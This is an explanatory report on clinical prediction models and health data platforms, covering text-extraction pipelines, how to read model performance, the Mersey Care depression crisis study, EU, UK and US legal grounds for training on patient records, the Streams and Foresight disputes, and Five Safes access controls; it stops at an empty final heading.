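# Clinical prediction models and health data platforms: requirements for provenance, privacy, documentation and audit

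## What are clinical prediction tools and health data platforms?

A clinical prediction model is a statistical or machine-learning model that estimates the probability that a patient has a condition now or will have some event later. Hospitals use these models to look for sepsis, predict readmission and decide who needs more extensive surgery. A model becomes a risk tool once clinicians consult it during care. Many models learn from electronic health records (EHRs), which are digital records of patients' care that contain free-text notes and coded entries such as diagnoses and prescriptions. Oliver, Arribas and colleagues explain in *Using Electronic Health Records to Facilitate Precision Psychiatry* that EHRs suit psychiatry because they cover large, representative groups of patients and because the same record system can later display the model's estimate.

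A health data platform is the set of systems and rules that organisations use to store patient records, link them and make them available for other uses. NHS Cheshire and Merseyside's *Cheshire and Merseyside Secure Data Environment (SDE)* describes a regional platform that links records from GP practices, hospitals, community and mental health services and social care for research and service planning. A secure data environment is a controlled workspace where approved people analyse records without removing them. Other platforms support daily operations. Mersey Care, an NHS trust that provides mental health care around Liverpool, runs a hub on the NHS Federated Data Platform, where staff combine operational data from separate systems.

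Building a model from patient records is a secondary use, meaning a use for some purpose other than caring for the patient the record describes. Laws, regulators and professional bodies require four things of people who do this. Provenance is a traceable account of where the data came from and what people did to them. Privacy means that the work must not expose patients. Documentation is a written statement of what the model is for, how its developers built it and how well it performs. Auditability means that someone else can check afterwards what the model did and what people did with its output.

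### From the clinic to the score

Suppose a community nurse visits a woman with depression and afterwards types a note saying that she is sleeping badly, denies suicidal thoughts and had a brother in hospital last year. The nurse also picks a diagnosis code and renews a prescription. These entries are structured data, but most of what the nurse learned is in the note. This is typical of the NHS, where around 80% of patient data is in notes, letters and other unstructured documents, according to *CogStack*, in which the NIHR Maudsley BRC, a London research centre, describes software it helped to build.

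The record will also have gaps. Jackson, Kartoglu and colleagues (2018), in *CogStack*, describe installing that software at King's College Hospital in London, where they had no GP records. They point out that a researcher who reuses the record years later cannot ask the patient about a gap or contradiction, as a clinician could. A model builder therefore needs provenance information that shows which services contributed to the record and which did not.

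The next step is extraction. CogStack periodically checks a hospital's databases for new entries and converts Word files and PDFs into plain text. It runs character recognition on scanned pages, attaches structured details such as the patient's age, and loads everything into a search engine. Annotation software then matches phrases in the text to concepts in a medical vocabulary, so that "kidney failure" and "failure of kidneys" receive the same code. *Multi-domain Clinical Natural Language Processing with MedCAT* (Kraljevic, Searle and colleagues, 2020) explains how one such program handles ambiguous terms. MedCAT first learns which words tend to surround a concept's unambiguous names. To decide whether "hr" means "hour" or "heart rate", it compares the surrounding words with those it has learned. Another classifier labels whether a symptom was denied, occurred in the past or affected someone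 else. If that classifier fails on the nurse's note, the extracted data will wrongly attribute to the patient the suicidal thoughts she denied and her brother's hospital stay.

Such failures are common enough to matter. Kraljevic and colleagues report that MedCAT had F1 scores between 0.448 and 0.738 on public datasets, compared with 0.429 to 0.650 for earlier tools. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of annotations that are right with the share of true mentions found. MedCAT's score exceeded 0.94 in London hospitals after clinicians had corrected several thousand examples. Jackson and colleagues report that an older program, Bio-YODIE, chose the right concept with 92.6% accuracy once it had the right phrase. In mental health notes, its F1 was 0.751 for finding the exact phrase and 0.523 when it also had to get the type of concept right. These errors carry over into any prediction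 model that uses the annotations, so the model's provenance has to cover the annotation software and its version as well as the hospital that supplied the notes.

Before secondary use, the platform's staff usually pseudonymise the records by replacing names and NHS numbers with codes that someone with the key could still link back to patients. Free text is harder to pseudonymise because identifiers appear mid-sentence and are sometimes misspelt. The CogStack tool looks up each patient's known details and masks any text that closely resembles them. Jackson and colleagues tested it on 1,000 simulated documents containing distorted addresses. The tool masked 95.5% of the address words when 3% of characters were mistyped, 82.0% when 20% were mistyped, and 11.0% in text that imitated very poor scans. Only about 4% of the hospital's documents needed character recognition, and many of those were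 presumably cleaner than the worst simulation. Still, masking alone is not enough to protect privacy, which is one reason platforms also control who can access the data and what they can take out.

To train a model, the builder first chooses a prediction window, which is the period the forecast covers (such as the next 28 days), and an outcome, which is the event to predict. The builder must turn the outcome into a rule that a computer can apply to records. "Crisis" might mean an emergency referral, an admission or a call to a crisis line, and each rule marks different patients as cases. A hospital therefore cannot tell what a score predicts unless the documentation states the rule. *Whose Truth Is Ground Truth?* tested how much the rule matters by training models on different labels for depression. The clinicians' label gave the best results overall, but a label based on a cut-off in patients'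 own questionnaire answers gave better sensitivity, meaning that the model caught a larger share of the cases.

The builder then tests the model on patients it has not seen. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes internal validation, which uses patients from the same population as the training data, from external validation, which uses patients from another place, period or setting. A model that passes internal validation can still fail external validation because it has learned patterns specific to one hospital's record-keeping. A hospital considering buying the model therefore needs documentation of which type of validation it passed and which patients were used.

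In live use, the model takes the patient's current record and returns a probability, and the software shows clinicians a flag if the probability is high enough. The flag may arrive too late, or a busy team may ignore it. If the patient comes to harm, people can check what the screen showed in an audit log, a time-stamped record of who or what accessed data, ran a model or acted on its output. The design of the software affects how much there is to log. *Design and implementation of a natural language processing system* describes MiADE, which runs MedCAT on a clinician's note in real time and suggests codes for the clinician to accept or reject. A log can capture each of those decisions.

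Monitoring continues for as long as the tool is in use, because a model's performance changes as patients, records and care change. This is called drift. For example, a trust may switch record systems, or open a crisis service that changes which patients reach hospital. Staff can detect drift only by comparing past scores with what happened to the patients, so the tool has to be auditable before drift begins, with each score stored alongside the version of the model that produced it.

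### How to read a model's performance

To act on a predicted probability, someone has to choose a threshold, the probability at or above which the tool raises a flag. Van Calster and colleagues argue that the choice should rest on medical reasons, namely the consequences of a missed case and of a false alarm. A threshold of 10% implies that clinicians would accept up to nine unnecessary interventions for each necessary one.

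Suppose a tool with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity assesses 10,000 patients, 1% of whom will have a crisis within 28 days. Sensitivity is the percentage of patients with the event that the tool flags. Specificity is the percentage of patients without the event that it does not flag.

| | Crisis within 28 days | No crisis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 1,980 | 2,060 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 7,920 | 7,940 |
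| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The positive predictive value is the share of flags that are right, which here is 80 out of 2,060, or about 4%. It is low because the tool wrongly flags 20% of the 9,900 people who would not have a crisis. In a clinic where 10% of patients have one, 31% of flags would be right at the same sensitivity and specificity, so a tool can look sensible in one service and burdensome in another. Overall accuracy is also a poor guide, because a tool that never flagged anybody would classify 99% of these patients correctly, compared with 80% for this one.

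Whether 4% is tolerable depends on what a flag leads to. Van Calster and colleagues recommend a measure called net benefit, which is the number of true cases flagged minus the number of false alarms, with each false alarm weighted by its harm. If nine false alarms do as much harm as flagging one true case does good, the net benefit is 80 minus 1,980/9, or −140, and the service would do better without the tool. If a flag leads only to a short phone call, and the team would accept 50 wasted calls to reach one person in time, the net benefit is 80 minus 1,980/50, or about +40. Phoning all 10,000 patients would score −98 with the same weighting, so the tool is worth using in this case.

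Developers more often report the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient who has the event above a random patient who does not. A value of 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. The AUC summarizes ranking across all thresholds and ignores the harm mistakes cause. For this reason, Van Calster and colleagues say that no AUC value is high enough to make a model "useful".

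The AUC also does not measure calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. When a well-calibrated model assigns patients a 10% risk, about 10% of them have the event. Van Calster and colleagues illustrate the difference with ADNEX, a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. In 894 women whose data were not used to build it, ADNEX reached an AUC of 0.91, yet there were 23% more malignant tumours than its probabilities implied. Dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would not change the AUC, but even women at extreme risk would then fall below any sensible threshold for advanced surgery.

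### The Mersey Care study

*Trustworthy Data and AI Environments for Clinical Prediction* (Msosa, Grauslys and colleagues, 2023) reports a study at the Mersey Care trust that tested the feasibility of an environment for predicting mental health crisis in people with depression. The researchers pseudonymised a large EHR from the trust, loaded it into CogStack to recover the text of the clinical notes, and annotated all the notes with both MedCAT and Bio-YODIE. They then identified cases of crisis among patients with depression and trained models on the coded entries and annotated text together.

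The team compared three types of model. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees. Gradient boosting also uses trees but adds them one at a time, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) is a neural network that reads events in sequence and can therefore use their timing. An LSTM that received only the 1,000 features ranked most important by the random forest, arranged in time, performed best. Its mean AUC was 0.901 (standard deviation 0.006) on the training data and 0.810 (standard deviation 0.01) on held-out data.

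The drop is many times larger than those standard deviations, so chance variation between runs is unlikely to explain it. The probable cause is overfitting. A flexible model learns real patterns in its training records, but also coincidences, such as an odd phrase that two or three patients in crisis happened to share. These coincidences raise the model's score on the training records but don't help it with new patients. The model misranked about 10 in every 100 pairs of patients from the training data and 19 in every 100 held-out pairs, and the held-out result is the one to quote.

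An AUC of 0.810 is respectable but weaker than the performance of the imaginary tool above. If the scores of patients with and without a crisis follow bell curves of equal width, that AUC corresponds to a sensitivity and specificity of about 73% each. At a crisis rate of 1%, fewer than 3% of flags would be correct. This is a rough conversion, and Mersey Care's true crisis rate may differ, but it suggests how much work false alarms could create for a clinical team.

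Msosa and colleagues also considered psychiatrists' views alongside their technical results, and concluded that there were now opportunities to refine such models and build them into decision support at the point of care. This conclusion supports further development but does not establish that the model was ready for use. All the records came from one trust, so the AUC does not show how well the model would rank patients elsewhere. Work on existing records also cannot show whether a warning changes what clinicians do or prevents a crisis. That would require a prospective test in which clinical teams receive live predictions.

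Work on the model appears to have moved slowly since. The University of Liverpool's *AI-based Virtual Environment for Risk Tracking in Mental Health (AVERT)* presents a prototype with the same aim and clinical partner, though the university does not say that it came from the 2023 study. The planned next steps are a larger, more recent dataset, more involvement from Mersey Care's clinicians, and better reliability. Msosa has also registered a project at South London and Maudsley NHS Foundation Trust, *Predicting crisis-risk from mental health records*, which extends the question to severe mental illness. The entry gives no results.

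The platforms have grown much faster. Iain Buchan, who co-wrote the study, co-leads the Mental Health Research for Innovation Centre, which Mersey Care hosts with the University of Liverpool. Leeming and colleagues describe the research environment the centre has built, where researchers can develop tools using linked records and free text, then deploy them directly in mental health care. Digital Health's *Mersey Care to launch mental health research data platform* (2025) reported that Mersey Care received more than £2.7 million in November 2025 to set up a national secure data environment for mental health research. The project involves 12 universities, seven mental health trusts and all 11 NHS secure data environments. By July 2026, NIHR MH-TRC's *Mental Health Translational Research Collaboration (MH-TRC) Newsletter* (2026) described the environment as a new service in which approved researchers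 can link and analyse de-identified data.

CogStack now runs in 16 NHS trusts and three regional secure data environments, according to NIHR Maudsley BRC. Its developers have also launched a company to take it to more hospitals, according to King's College London's *New spinout CogStack is unlocking the power of healthcare data through AI* (2025). None of these announcements reports that the depression model is being used on patients.

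### Four kinds of rule

The rules on provenance, privacy, documentation and auditability that apply to a project like this one differ widely in force. Legislatures make binding law, and breaking it can lead to fines or an order to stop. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation and the EU AI Act are both binding law. The AI Act places duties on the provider, which develops and markets an AI system, and on the deployer, such as a hospital, which uses it. Regulators issue guidance to explain how they interpret the law. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration publishes guidance on which decision-support software it regards as a medical device. A company may depart from guidance without breaking the law, but it then has to persuade the regulator that its own interpretation is right.

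Technical standards are specifications meant to help separate systems work together. MiADE exchanges data with the hospital's record system in a format called HL7 CDA, and its developers say they can readily adapt it to a newer standard, FHIR. Adopting a standard does not guarantee compatibility. Jackson and colleagues found that vendors used different versions of such standards and interpreted them differently, so integration only partly succeeded.

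Voluntary frameworks bind only those who adopt them. They include the performance measures that Van Calster and colleagues recommend and the model card, a short structured document describing a model's purpose, training data, performance and limits. They also include guidelines from Jones, Barber and colleagues (2026) on what people with personal or family experience of mental ill health want from researchers who use free-text records without consent.

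A voluntary framework also becomes binding on a supplier when a hospital writes it into a purchasing contract, and a legislature can give a technical standard legal effect by referring to it in a statute.

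## When may patient records be used to train a model?

Training a crisis model and running it on a patient involve the same records, but the law treats them as different uses. When a trust runs a finished model on a woman with depression, staff are using her data to care for her, as she would expect. When developers train the model, they use her record alongside thousands of others to help future patients, and she may never find out. The EU, the UK and the US therefore all give clinicians wide freedom to use records for care, but require developers to have a separate legal ground for training.

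Using patient records for care and using them to train a model require separate permissions. A nurse's right to read a note does not entitle the trust to send it to a software company. A research approval usually names a team, a dataset and a question, and it usually assumes that the team will never learn who the patients are. Clinicians need to know which patient a risk score belongs to, so the approval that covered training cannot cover live use. The trust needs a separate legal basis for live use, which is also subject to medical device law and limits on automated decisions. The hardest cases fall between training and live use, when a hospital tests a tool on real patients' records before anyone relies on it.

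### Grounds under the GDPR

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), anyone who processes personal data needs one of the six lawful bases in Article 6. A public hospital usually relies on its task in the public interest, and a company on its legitimate interests, which it must weigh against those of the patients.

Health data also fall under Article 9, which bans their processing unless an exception applies. One exception covers health care provided by professionals who owe a duty of secrecy, and a hospital would normally rely on it to run a model on a patient. Training a model usually needs either the patient's explicit consent or the exception for scientific research. The research exception requires safeguards, such as pseudonymisation, and a basis in EU or national law. National laws differ, so whether a hospital can train a model without consent may depend on which member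 state it is in.

The GDPR also forbids organisations from reusing data for a purpose incompatible with the original one. Under Article 5, research is presumed compatible if the required safeguards are in place, which helps developers who want to use old patient notes. They still need an Article 9 exception, and a company that is only improving a product may struggle to show that its work is research.

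### When coded records count as personal data

None of these rules apply to anonymous data, so it matters a great deal whether pseudonymised notes are personal data when held by someone without the key. The EU's Court of Justice addressed this in September 2025 in EDPS v SRB, a case about a failed bank.

The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that winds up failing banks, had to decide whether to compensate former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular (Court of Justice of the EU, *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept*, 2025). It invited them to comment, replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which did not have the key linking codes to names. The SRB's privacy notice had not mentioned Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's own institutions, decided that the SRB had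 broken its duty to tell people who would receive their data. A lower court annulled that decision in 2023, and the Court of Justice overturned the annulment.

Jones Day's *CJEU Clarifies Scope of Personal Data in EDPS v SRB Decision* (2025) summarises the main holdings. A personal opinion always relates to the person who holds it. Coded data are personal data for a recipient only if that recipient could reasonably identify someone from them. The duty to inform people applies when an organisation collects their data, so the SRB should have named Deloitte as a recipient whether or not Deloitte could identify them. The court was interpreting the EU institutions' data protection regulation, but Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* points out that the GDPR defines "personal data" and "pseudonymisation" identically, so the reasoning also applies to the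 GDPR.

A hospital that replaces patient identifiers with codes but keeps the key still holds personal data, and it must tell patients what kinds of organisation will receive the data. The same records may not be personal data for a university team that lacks the key and has no reasonable way to work out who the patients are. That condition might be met for a table of blood results, but it is much harder to meet for free text. Masking software misses some identifiers, and a nurse's note about a brother's hospital stay can identify a family without naming anyone. A developer would be wise to assume that clinical notes remain personal data for everyone who can read them.

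The European Commission proposed changing the definition of personal data in November 2025, in its Digital Omnibus package. The amendment would make it easier to argue that data are not personal for one organisation even if another could identify the people in them. It has not been adopted. The member states want to keep the present definition and add wording on pseudonymisation, according to the position announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) on 21 October 2026. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the EDPS had warned that the amendment "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data". Negotiations between the institutions cannot start until the European Parliament also has a position, and its talks have stalled over a split in the largest party group, according to *Digital Omnibus*, a December 2026 article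 by the Swedish business confederation Svenskt Näringsliv.

The Council's position would still loosen the rules on using sensitive data to train AI. The privacy campaign group noyb objects most strongly to this part, which its *AI* (2026) describes as "creating massive loopholes for AI". The Council's position is still only a negotiating position, so a hospital planning a project now has to work with the existing legal text and the SRB ruling.

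### Permits under the European Health Data Space

The GDPR may allow a hospital to share records for research, but it does not require the hospital to do so. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2025/327* (2025), which establishes the European Health Data Space, will require hospitals and other data holders to supply records when a national authority, called a health data access body, grants someone a permit to use them.

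The permitted purposes include public health, policy-making, official statistics, education and scientific research. A&O Shearman's *European Health Data Space Regulation sets requirements for electronic health record systems* notes that research covers training, testing and evaluating algorithms, including those in medical devices and AI systems. Both companies and universities can apply, but their work must contribute to public health or to the quality and safety of care, and aim to benefit patients, health professionals or health administrators.

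The Regulation also forbids using the data to make decisions that harm the people it describes, set insurance premiums or loan terms, screen job applicants, advertise, or develop harmful products such as tobacco. An insurer could not get a permit to train a crisis model for pricing its policies, even if a hospital could get one to train the same model on the same records for use in care.

To get a permit, a developer tells the access body what it wants to find out, which data it needs and how it will protect the data. Anonymous data are the default, and a developer who wants pseudonymised records has to explain why anonymous ones would not be enough. The body normally has three months to decide and can take another three. If the body approves the application, the developer works on the records in a secure data environment, must not try to identify anyone, and must publish the results within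 18 months of finishing. A permit can last up to ten years, with one extension of up to ten more.

The developer does not need patients' consent, but patients have a right to opt out at any time without giving a reason, and they can later reverse that choice. An opt-out does not affect permits that the access body has already issued, so a patient who objects after reading about a project will usually be too late to leave it. Member states may pass laws that let public bodies override opt-outs for certain important public-interest work.

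Little of this is in effect yet. According to EU Monitor's *Regulation 2025/327*, the Regulation entered into force in March 2025 and generally applies from 26 March 2027. The chapter on secondary use, which contains the permitted and forbidden purposes, the permits and the opt-out, mostly applies from 26 March 2029, and extends to genetic and clinical trial data in March 2031. Until then, developers in the EU depend on the GDPR, national law and the willingness of individual hospitals.

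### Operations, research and de-identification under HIPAA

In the United States, the main requirements are in the Privacy Rule, issued under HIPAA, a 1996 statute. The rule applies to health care providers, insurers and the contractors that handle data for them. A hospital does not need patients' permission to use identifiable records for treatment, payment or "health care operations". A clinician who runs a risk tool on a patient is providing treatment.

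Operations include quality improvement, as long as the main purpose is not to produce generalisable knowledge. A hospital that builds a crisis model to improve its own service can therefore classify the work as operations. If the same team builds the same model mainly to publish it, the work is research and must meet further requirements. This distinction is awkward because the records and the code may be identical and only the team's intentions differ. The rule also favours models that a hospital builds for itself and never shows to anyone else.

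For research, the hospital needs each patient's written authorisation or a waiver from an ethics board or privacy board. To grant a waiver, the board must find that the project poses no more than minimal risk to privacy and would be impractical without the waiver or without identifiable data. If a researcher signs an agreement on how the data will be used, the hospital can also release a "limited data set", which leaves out names and other direct identifiers but keeps dates and towns.

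De-identified data fall outside HIPAA altogether, and a hospital may even sell them. There are two ways to reach that status:

- **Safe Harbor.** The hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier. These include names, phone numbers, record numbers, all dates more precise than a year, and most geographical detail below the level of a state. The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that what remains could identify someone.
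- **Expert Determination.** A person with suitable statistical expertise concludes that the risk of identification is very small and documents the analysis.

Safe Harbor appeals to hospitals because they can follow it as a checklist, but European law has no equivalent. Under the GDPR, records are personal data if someone has means reasonably likely to identify a person, so records that satisfy Safe Harbor may still be personal data in the EU. Safe Harbor also removes information that some models need. The best Mersey Care model used the timing of events, and developers cannot train a model to forecast the next 28 days from records that give only the year. They could replace dates with the number of days between events, but the notes would still contain many dates. Expert Determination or a limited data set would suit such a project better.

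### Confidentiality in the United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR's main provisions after leaving the EU, so developers still need a lawful basis under Article 6 and an exception under Article 9. UK law also explicitly separates training from use. An organisation that relies on the research provisions may not use the data to take measures or make decisions about a particular person, unless it is carrying out approved medical research.

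The common law duty of confidentiality also applies, so a project that satisfies data protection law can still breach confidence. Under this duty, a professional may not pass on what a patient has said in confidence unless the patient agrees, a statute provides for it, or there is an overriding public interest. Courts and regulators accept implied consent when staff share information for direct care, but not for research.

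Section 251 of the NHS Act 2006, which covers England and Wales, allows a project to apply to have the duty of confidentiality lifted for a specific flow of data if asking patients is impracticable and anonymous data would not be enough. The Confidentiality Advisory Group, an independent panel that includes lay members, reviews the application. The Health Research Authority then decides on research projects and the Secretary of State for Health decides on others. Approved projects must still comply with data protection law. Some projects do not need this approval because a trust's own staff remove the identifiers before researchers see the records.

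Patients in England can also register a National Data Opt-Out, which stops health bodies from using their confidential information for research and planning. It applies to data shared under section 251. It does not apply if the patient has consented to the study, if a law requires the disclosure, or if the data are anonymous by the regulator's standard. The records of a patient who has opted out may therefore still be used to train a model, if the organisation has concluded that its de-identified records no longer count as confidential information.

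### Streams

Streams was an app that warned clinicians about acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. In 2015 the Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust gave DeepMind, Google's AI subsidiary, identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients to develop and test the app. Streams applied a standard NHS formula to blood results, and DeepMind did not train a model on the records. The case still matters to model builders because the trust argued that patients had given implied consent, since Streams was for direct care.

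The Information Commissioner, the UK's data protection regulator, rejected this in July 2017 and found that the trust had broken the Data Protection Act 1998. When DeepMind received the records, the app was undergoing safety testing and no clinician was using it to treat anyone. The great majority of the patients did not have a kidney injury. They would not reasonably have expected a hospital to use their records for this, and they had no real chance to object because the trust had not told them properly. The Commissioner was also unconvinced that the test needed 1.6 million records. Fiona Caldicott, then the National Data Guardian, had already advised that implied consent was the wrong basis because the purpose was testing.

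The finding was against the trust, not DeepMind, because the trust was legally responsible for the data. There was no fine. The trust had to establish a proper legal basis for future tests, assess the effect on privacy and commission an audit, but it could continue using Streams in care.

Under the Commissioner's reasoning, whether a use of data counts as direct care depends on how it serves the patient at the time, not on the project's eventual benefit to patients. This test is sensible but inconvenient for hospitals, which often want to run a new model silently on live records for a few months to see how it performs. Following Streams, a hospital that does this should treat it as testing and find a legal ground that covers testing.

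### Foresight

Foresight caused a dispute even though its records stayed inside an NHS secure data environment, whereas in Streams they went from the hospital to a company. Foresight is a generative model that predicts the next event in a patient's medical history from the events recorded so far. According to NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*, researchers at University College London and King's College London trained it on de-identified records from about 57 million people in England. In *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs*, the NIHR UCLH Biomedical Research Centre says the model might predict events such as hospitalisation, heart attacks and new diagnoses, and argues that early warnings could shift the NHS towards prevention.

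The training data included GP records that the NHS had collected for Covid-19 research. Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns* reports that the British Medical Association (BMA) and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) said they had not known about this use. They could not tell whether NHS England had followed the correct processes, and their joint IT committee asked it to stop processing the data and refer itself to the Information Commissioner. In a statement from the RCGP (2025), the college's chair, Kamila Hawthorne, stressed that GPs are legally responsible for their patients' records. She wanted to be sure that nobody was using the data "beyond its scope". NHS England defended its privacy controls but paused the project in June 2025 while its data protection officer carried out a review.

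The GPs objected mainly to the purpose for which the records were used. They had supplied them for one use and then learned of another from the publicity. They did not allege that anyone had identified a patient or taken data out of the environment, so good security does not address their main objection.

There is little public information about what followed, and much of it comes from medConfidential, a campaign group openly hostile to the project. In a complaint to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), medConfidential (2025) argued that NHS England could not produce evidence that it had met its own decision-making obligations. The ICO released only part of its correspondence with NHS England about Foresight when someone asked for it (ICO, *IC-421499-H9Y4*, 2025).

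The researchers published a preprint in August 2026. medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) contends that the preprint contains no results from the secure environment, because the team had not asked for any outputs to be checked for release before the pause. If so, the public still has no measured evidence of how well the model works. The group also says that the project's web page still describes the project as paused.

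According to medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study*, a new Direction, a formal legal instruction to NHS England, ended the Covid-only limit on the GP dataset in 2026. A future project might therefore have clear legal authority for the kind of use that GPs challenged in 2025. But patients and GPs who accepted the collection because of the limit may reasonably feel that the government changed the terms afterwards.

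Control over GP records may change too. *Data sovereignty and stewardship* (Ali, 2026) explains that each practice now decides how to share its patients' records and is responsible for that decision. Ali, a trainee GP, fears that the Health Bill of May 2026 would move that control from clinicians to politicians by creating a Single Patient Record, which would combine a person's GP, hospital, mental health and social care information. The record is mainly for care, but the BMA (2026) complained that its GP committee had taken no part in discussions about who would have access or for what purposes. If practices lose control of the records, they will also lose the standing they had when they objected to Foresight.

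### Broad reuse or tighter consent?

The best argument for broad reuse is that requiring consent can make a model less accurate. Suppose a service has 10,000 patients, 100 of whom will have a crisis. Developers ask everyone for permission. Half of the other patients agree, but only 30% of the 100 do, perhaps because they are too unwell to answer. The training data then contain 30 crises among 4,980 people, a rate of 0.6%, and a model calibrated to those data would understate the true risk of 1% by about 40%. If developers could instead use every record except those of people who opt out, and 10% of the 100 and 5% of the other patients did so, the rate in the training data would be 0.95%.

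These numbers are invented to illustrate a real mechanism. Developers could correct the overall rate afterwards if they knew it, but they could not recover warning signs that appeared only in the missing records. The missing records would probably also come disproportionately from people in minority ethnic and low-income groups, who are less likely to take part in research (Kuo, O'Hanlon and colleagues, 2026, *Public perceptions of health data sharing for artificial intelligence research*).

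People who want tighter consent argue that the records exist only because patients trust clinicians. This matters most in mental health. A man who fears that strangers will read about his suicidal thoughts may not mention them to his nurse, which would harm both his care and any model later trained on his records. Breaches make the fear more reasonable. UK Biobank holds genetic and health data on half a million volunteers, and Rocher and Morley (2026), in *Protecting health data at UK Biobank*, argue that repeated leaks have undermined people's willingness to share. Those volunteers had all consented, so data still needs protection after people agree to share it.

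Evidence on public attitudes does not clearly support either side. In 2024, Kuo and colleagues presented three scenarios to 41 UK adults in eight online focus groups. Participants were most comfortable with a university cancer study that needed limited, specific data. They were more doubtful about a general research database when the request for their data came during a GP consultation about mental health, which is the scenario closest to a crisis model. They were most cautious when the data belonged to a child and would go abroad and to companies.

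Participants wanted a clear purpose, as little data used as possible, and consent that they could later withdraw. They regarded anonymisation as essential but fallible. Commercial involvement did not rule a project out, and one participant had no concerns about companies making money "as long as patients benefit". The study was small, and most participants had a long-term health condition. The researchers recruited through social media and a register of research volunteers, so the wider public may well be warier.

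Behaviour can also change quickly. In the summer of 2021, more than a million people in England opted out within about a month after the NHS announced a new central collection of GP data, and the government shelved the plan. News coverage probably contributes to such swings. Understanding Patient Data's *State of the Nation Report* (2026) found that coverage of the risks appears in national outlets such as the Daily Mail, which has 39 million monthly visitors, while coverage of the benefits appears largely in specialist titles such as HSJ, which has 85,000.

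On balance, the evidence favours an opt-out system with specific purposes and early notice over opt-in consent for every model. An opt-out keeps the data reasonably complete. Specific purposes and early notice meet much of what the focus groups asked for and would have addressed most of the GPs' objections to Foresight. The argument fails if organisations later widen the purpose without telling anyone, or define the data so that the opt-out does not apply.

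### The crisis model under each regime

Suppose that a mental health trust or hospital wants to train a model like Mersey Care's on its own notes and then use it.

| | Ground for training | Patient's power to refuse training | Ground for live use |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Public-interest task, plus research exception or explicit consent | Right to object, with exceptions; Health Data Space opt-out from March 2029 | Provision of health care |
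| England | As in the EU, plus consent or section 251 approval if researchers see confidential notes | Right to object, with exceptions; National Data Opt-Out for confidential information | Provision of health care, with implied consent |
| US | Operations for internal improvement; authorisation, waiver, limited data set or de-identification for research | May ask, but the hospital can usually say no | Treatment |

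In England, the Mersey Care study avoids some of the difficulty because its researchers worked on pseudonymised records. Whether such a project needs section 251 approval depends largely on who removes the identifiers and whether the remaining text could still identify a patient. A second trust that supplied notes for external validation would need to make its own decision, because the first trust's approval would not cover the second's patients. If Mersey Care wanted to run the model silently on current patients, the Streams case suggests that it could not rely on implied consent until clinicians were using the scores in care.

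An EU hospital can already train a model on its own notes if national law allows it. A company that wants notes from hospitals in several countries has to negotiate with each hospital under that country's law. From 2029 it could apply for permits instead, which should make it much easier to build a model on varied patients and test it elsewhere. It would have to convince an access body that it needed pseudonymised text, and the data would exclude patients who had opted out. The permit would not cover using the finished model on patients, so each hospital would need its own legal basis for that.

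A US hospital has the easiest start, because it can treat an internal model as part of its operations and begin without asking patients or an ethics board. It still has to leave out some material. A therapist's session notes, if kept apart from the main record, generally need the patient's authorisation, though ordinary progress notes in the main record do not. Separate federal rules protect records of addiction treatment, which many people with depression will have. If the hospital wants to publish the model or test it on another hospital's patients, the work is likely to be research, and the team would then need a waiver, a limited data set or an expert willing to certify thousands of pages of free text as de-identified.

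## How do health data platforms control what researchers can see and take out?

A legal ground for using patient records determines who may use them and why, but platforms also need practical controls to stop approved researchers from copying a table to a laptop or publishing a figure that exposes someone. Many organise these controls under the Five Safes framework, which the UK's Office for National Statistics first developed, according to Progress Educational Trust's *UK Biobank accepts data security recommendations* (2026).

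### The Five Safes

| Part | What the platform has to establish | Typical control |
|---|---|---|
| Safe projects | The work is lawful and has a public benefit | A committee reviews each application |
| Safe people | The researchers are competent and answerable | Training, a signed contract and a personal login |
| Safe settings | Nobody can copy the records elsewhere | A remote workspace with no internet access |
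| Safe data | The records reveal no more than the project needs | Pseudonymisation, fewer fields, broader age bands |
| Safe outputs | The results do not identify anyone | Staff inspect each file before it leaves |

A platform can relax one control if it tightens others. A hospital that publishes a dataset on the open web cannot control who uses it or where, so the data must be anonymous. A secure data environment controls who reads its records and what leaves, so it can hold much richer data, including clinical notes from which masking software has removed only some identifying details. But these records may put patients' privacy at risk if any of the other controls fails.

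### One project from application to release

Suppose a university team wants to predict crises in people with depression, using records from a mental health trust, GP practices and an ambulance service. The team's application states the research question, names everyone who will work on the project and lists each data field the team wants. A review committee can refuse the application or narrow it. For example, it might ask why the team needs dates of birth when ages would be enough.

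Once the project has approval and the platform has applied any opt-outs, staff link the records. The three services each put the woman's NHS number through the same keyed function, which always turns a given number into the same code. Nobody without the key can work back from the code to the number. The platform can join her records by matching codes, without handling her NHS number. Many platforms add a further code for each project, so two teams cannot combine their extracts.

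Researchers log in from their own computers and see an image of a desktop running on the platform's servers. They can read and analyse the records there, but they cannot paste them into an email. The platform also controls what comes in, because a malicious program could send records out and an outside list of names and birthdays could help someone identify patients. It logs who connected during each session, which tables they opened and what they ran.

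When the model is finished, the team puts the files it wants to take out into a holding area, often called an airlock. An output checker from outside the project inspects them. A table of AUC and calibration results would usually pass, but a chart with one dot per patient or a spreadsheet of individual predictions would not. The trained model is harder to judge because it may contain traces of the records it was trained on. The checker releases each file, refuses it or sends it back for changes, and keeps a copy of every file released.

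### Why one safe table can make another unsafe

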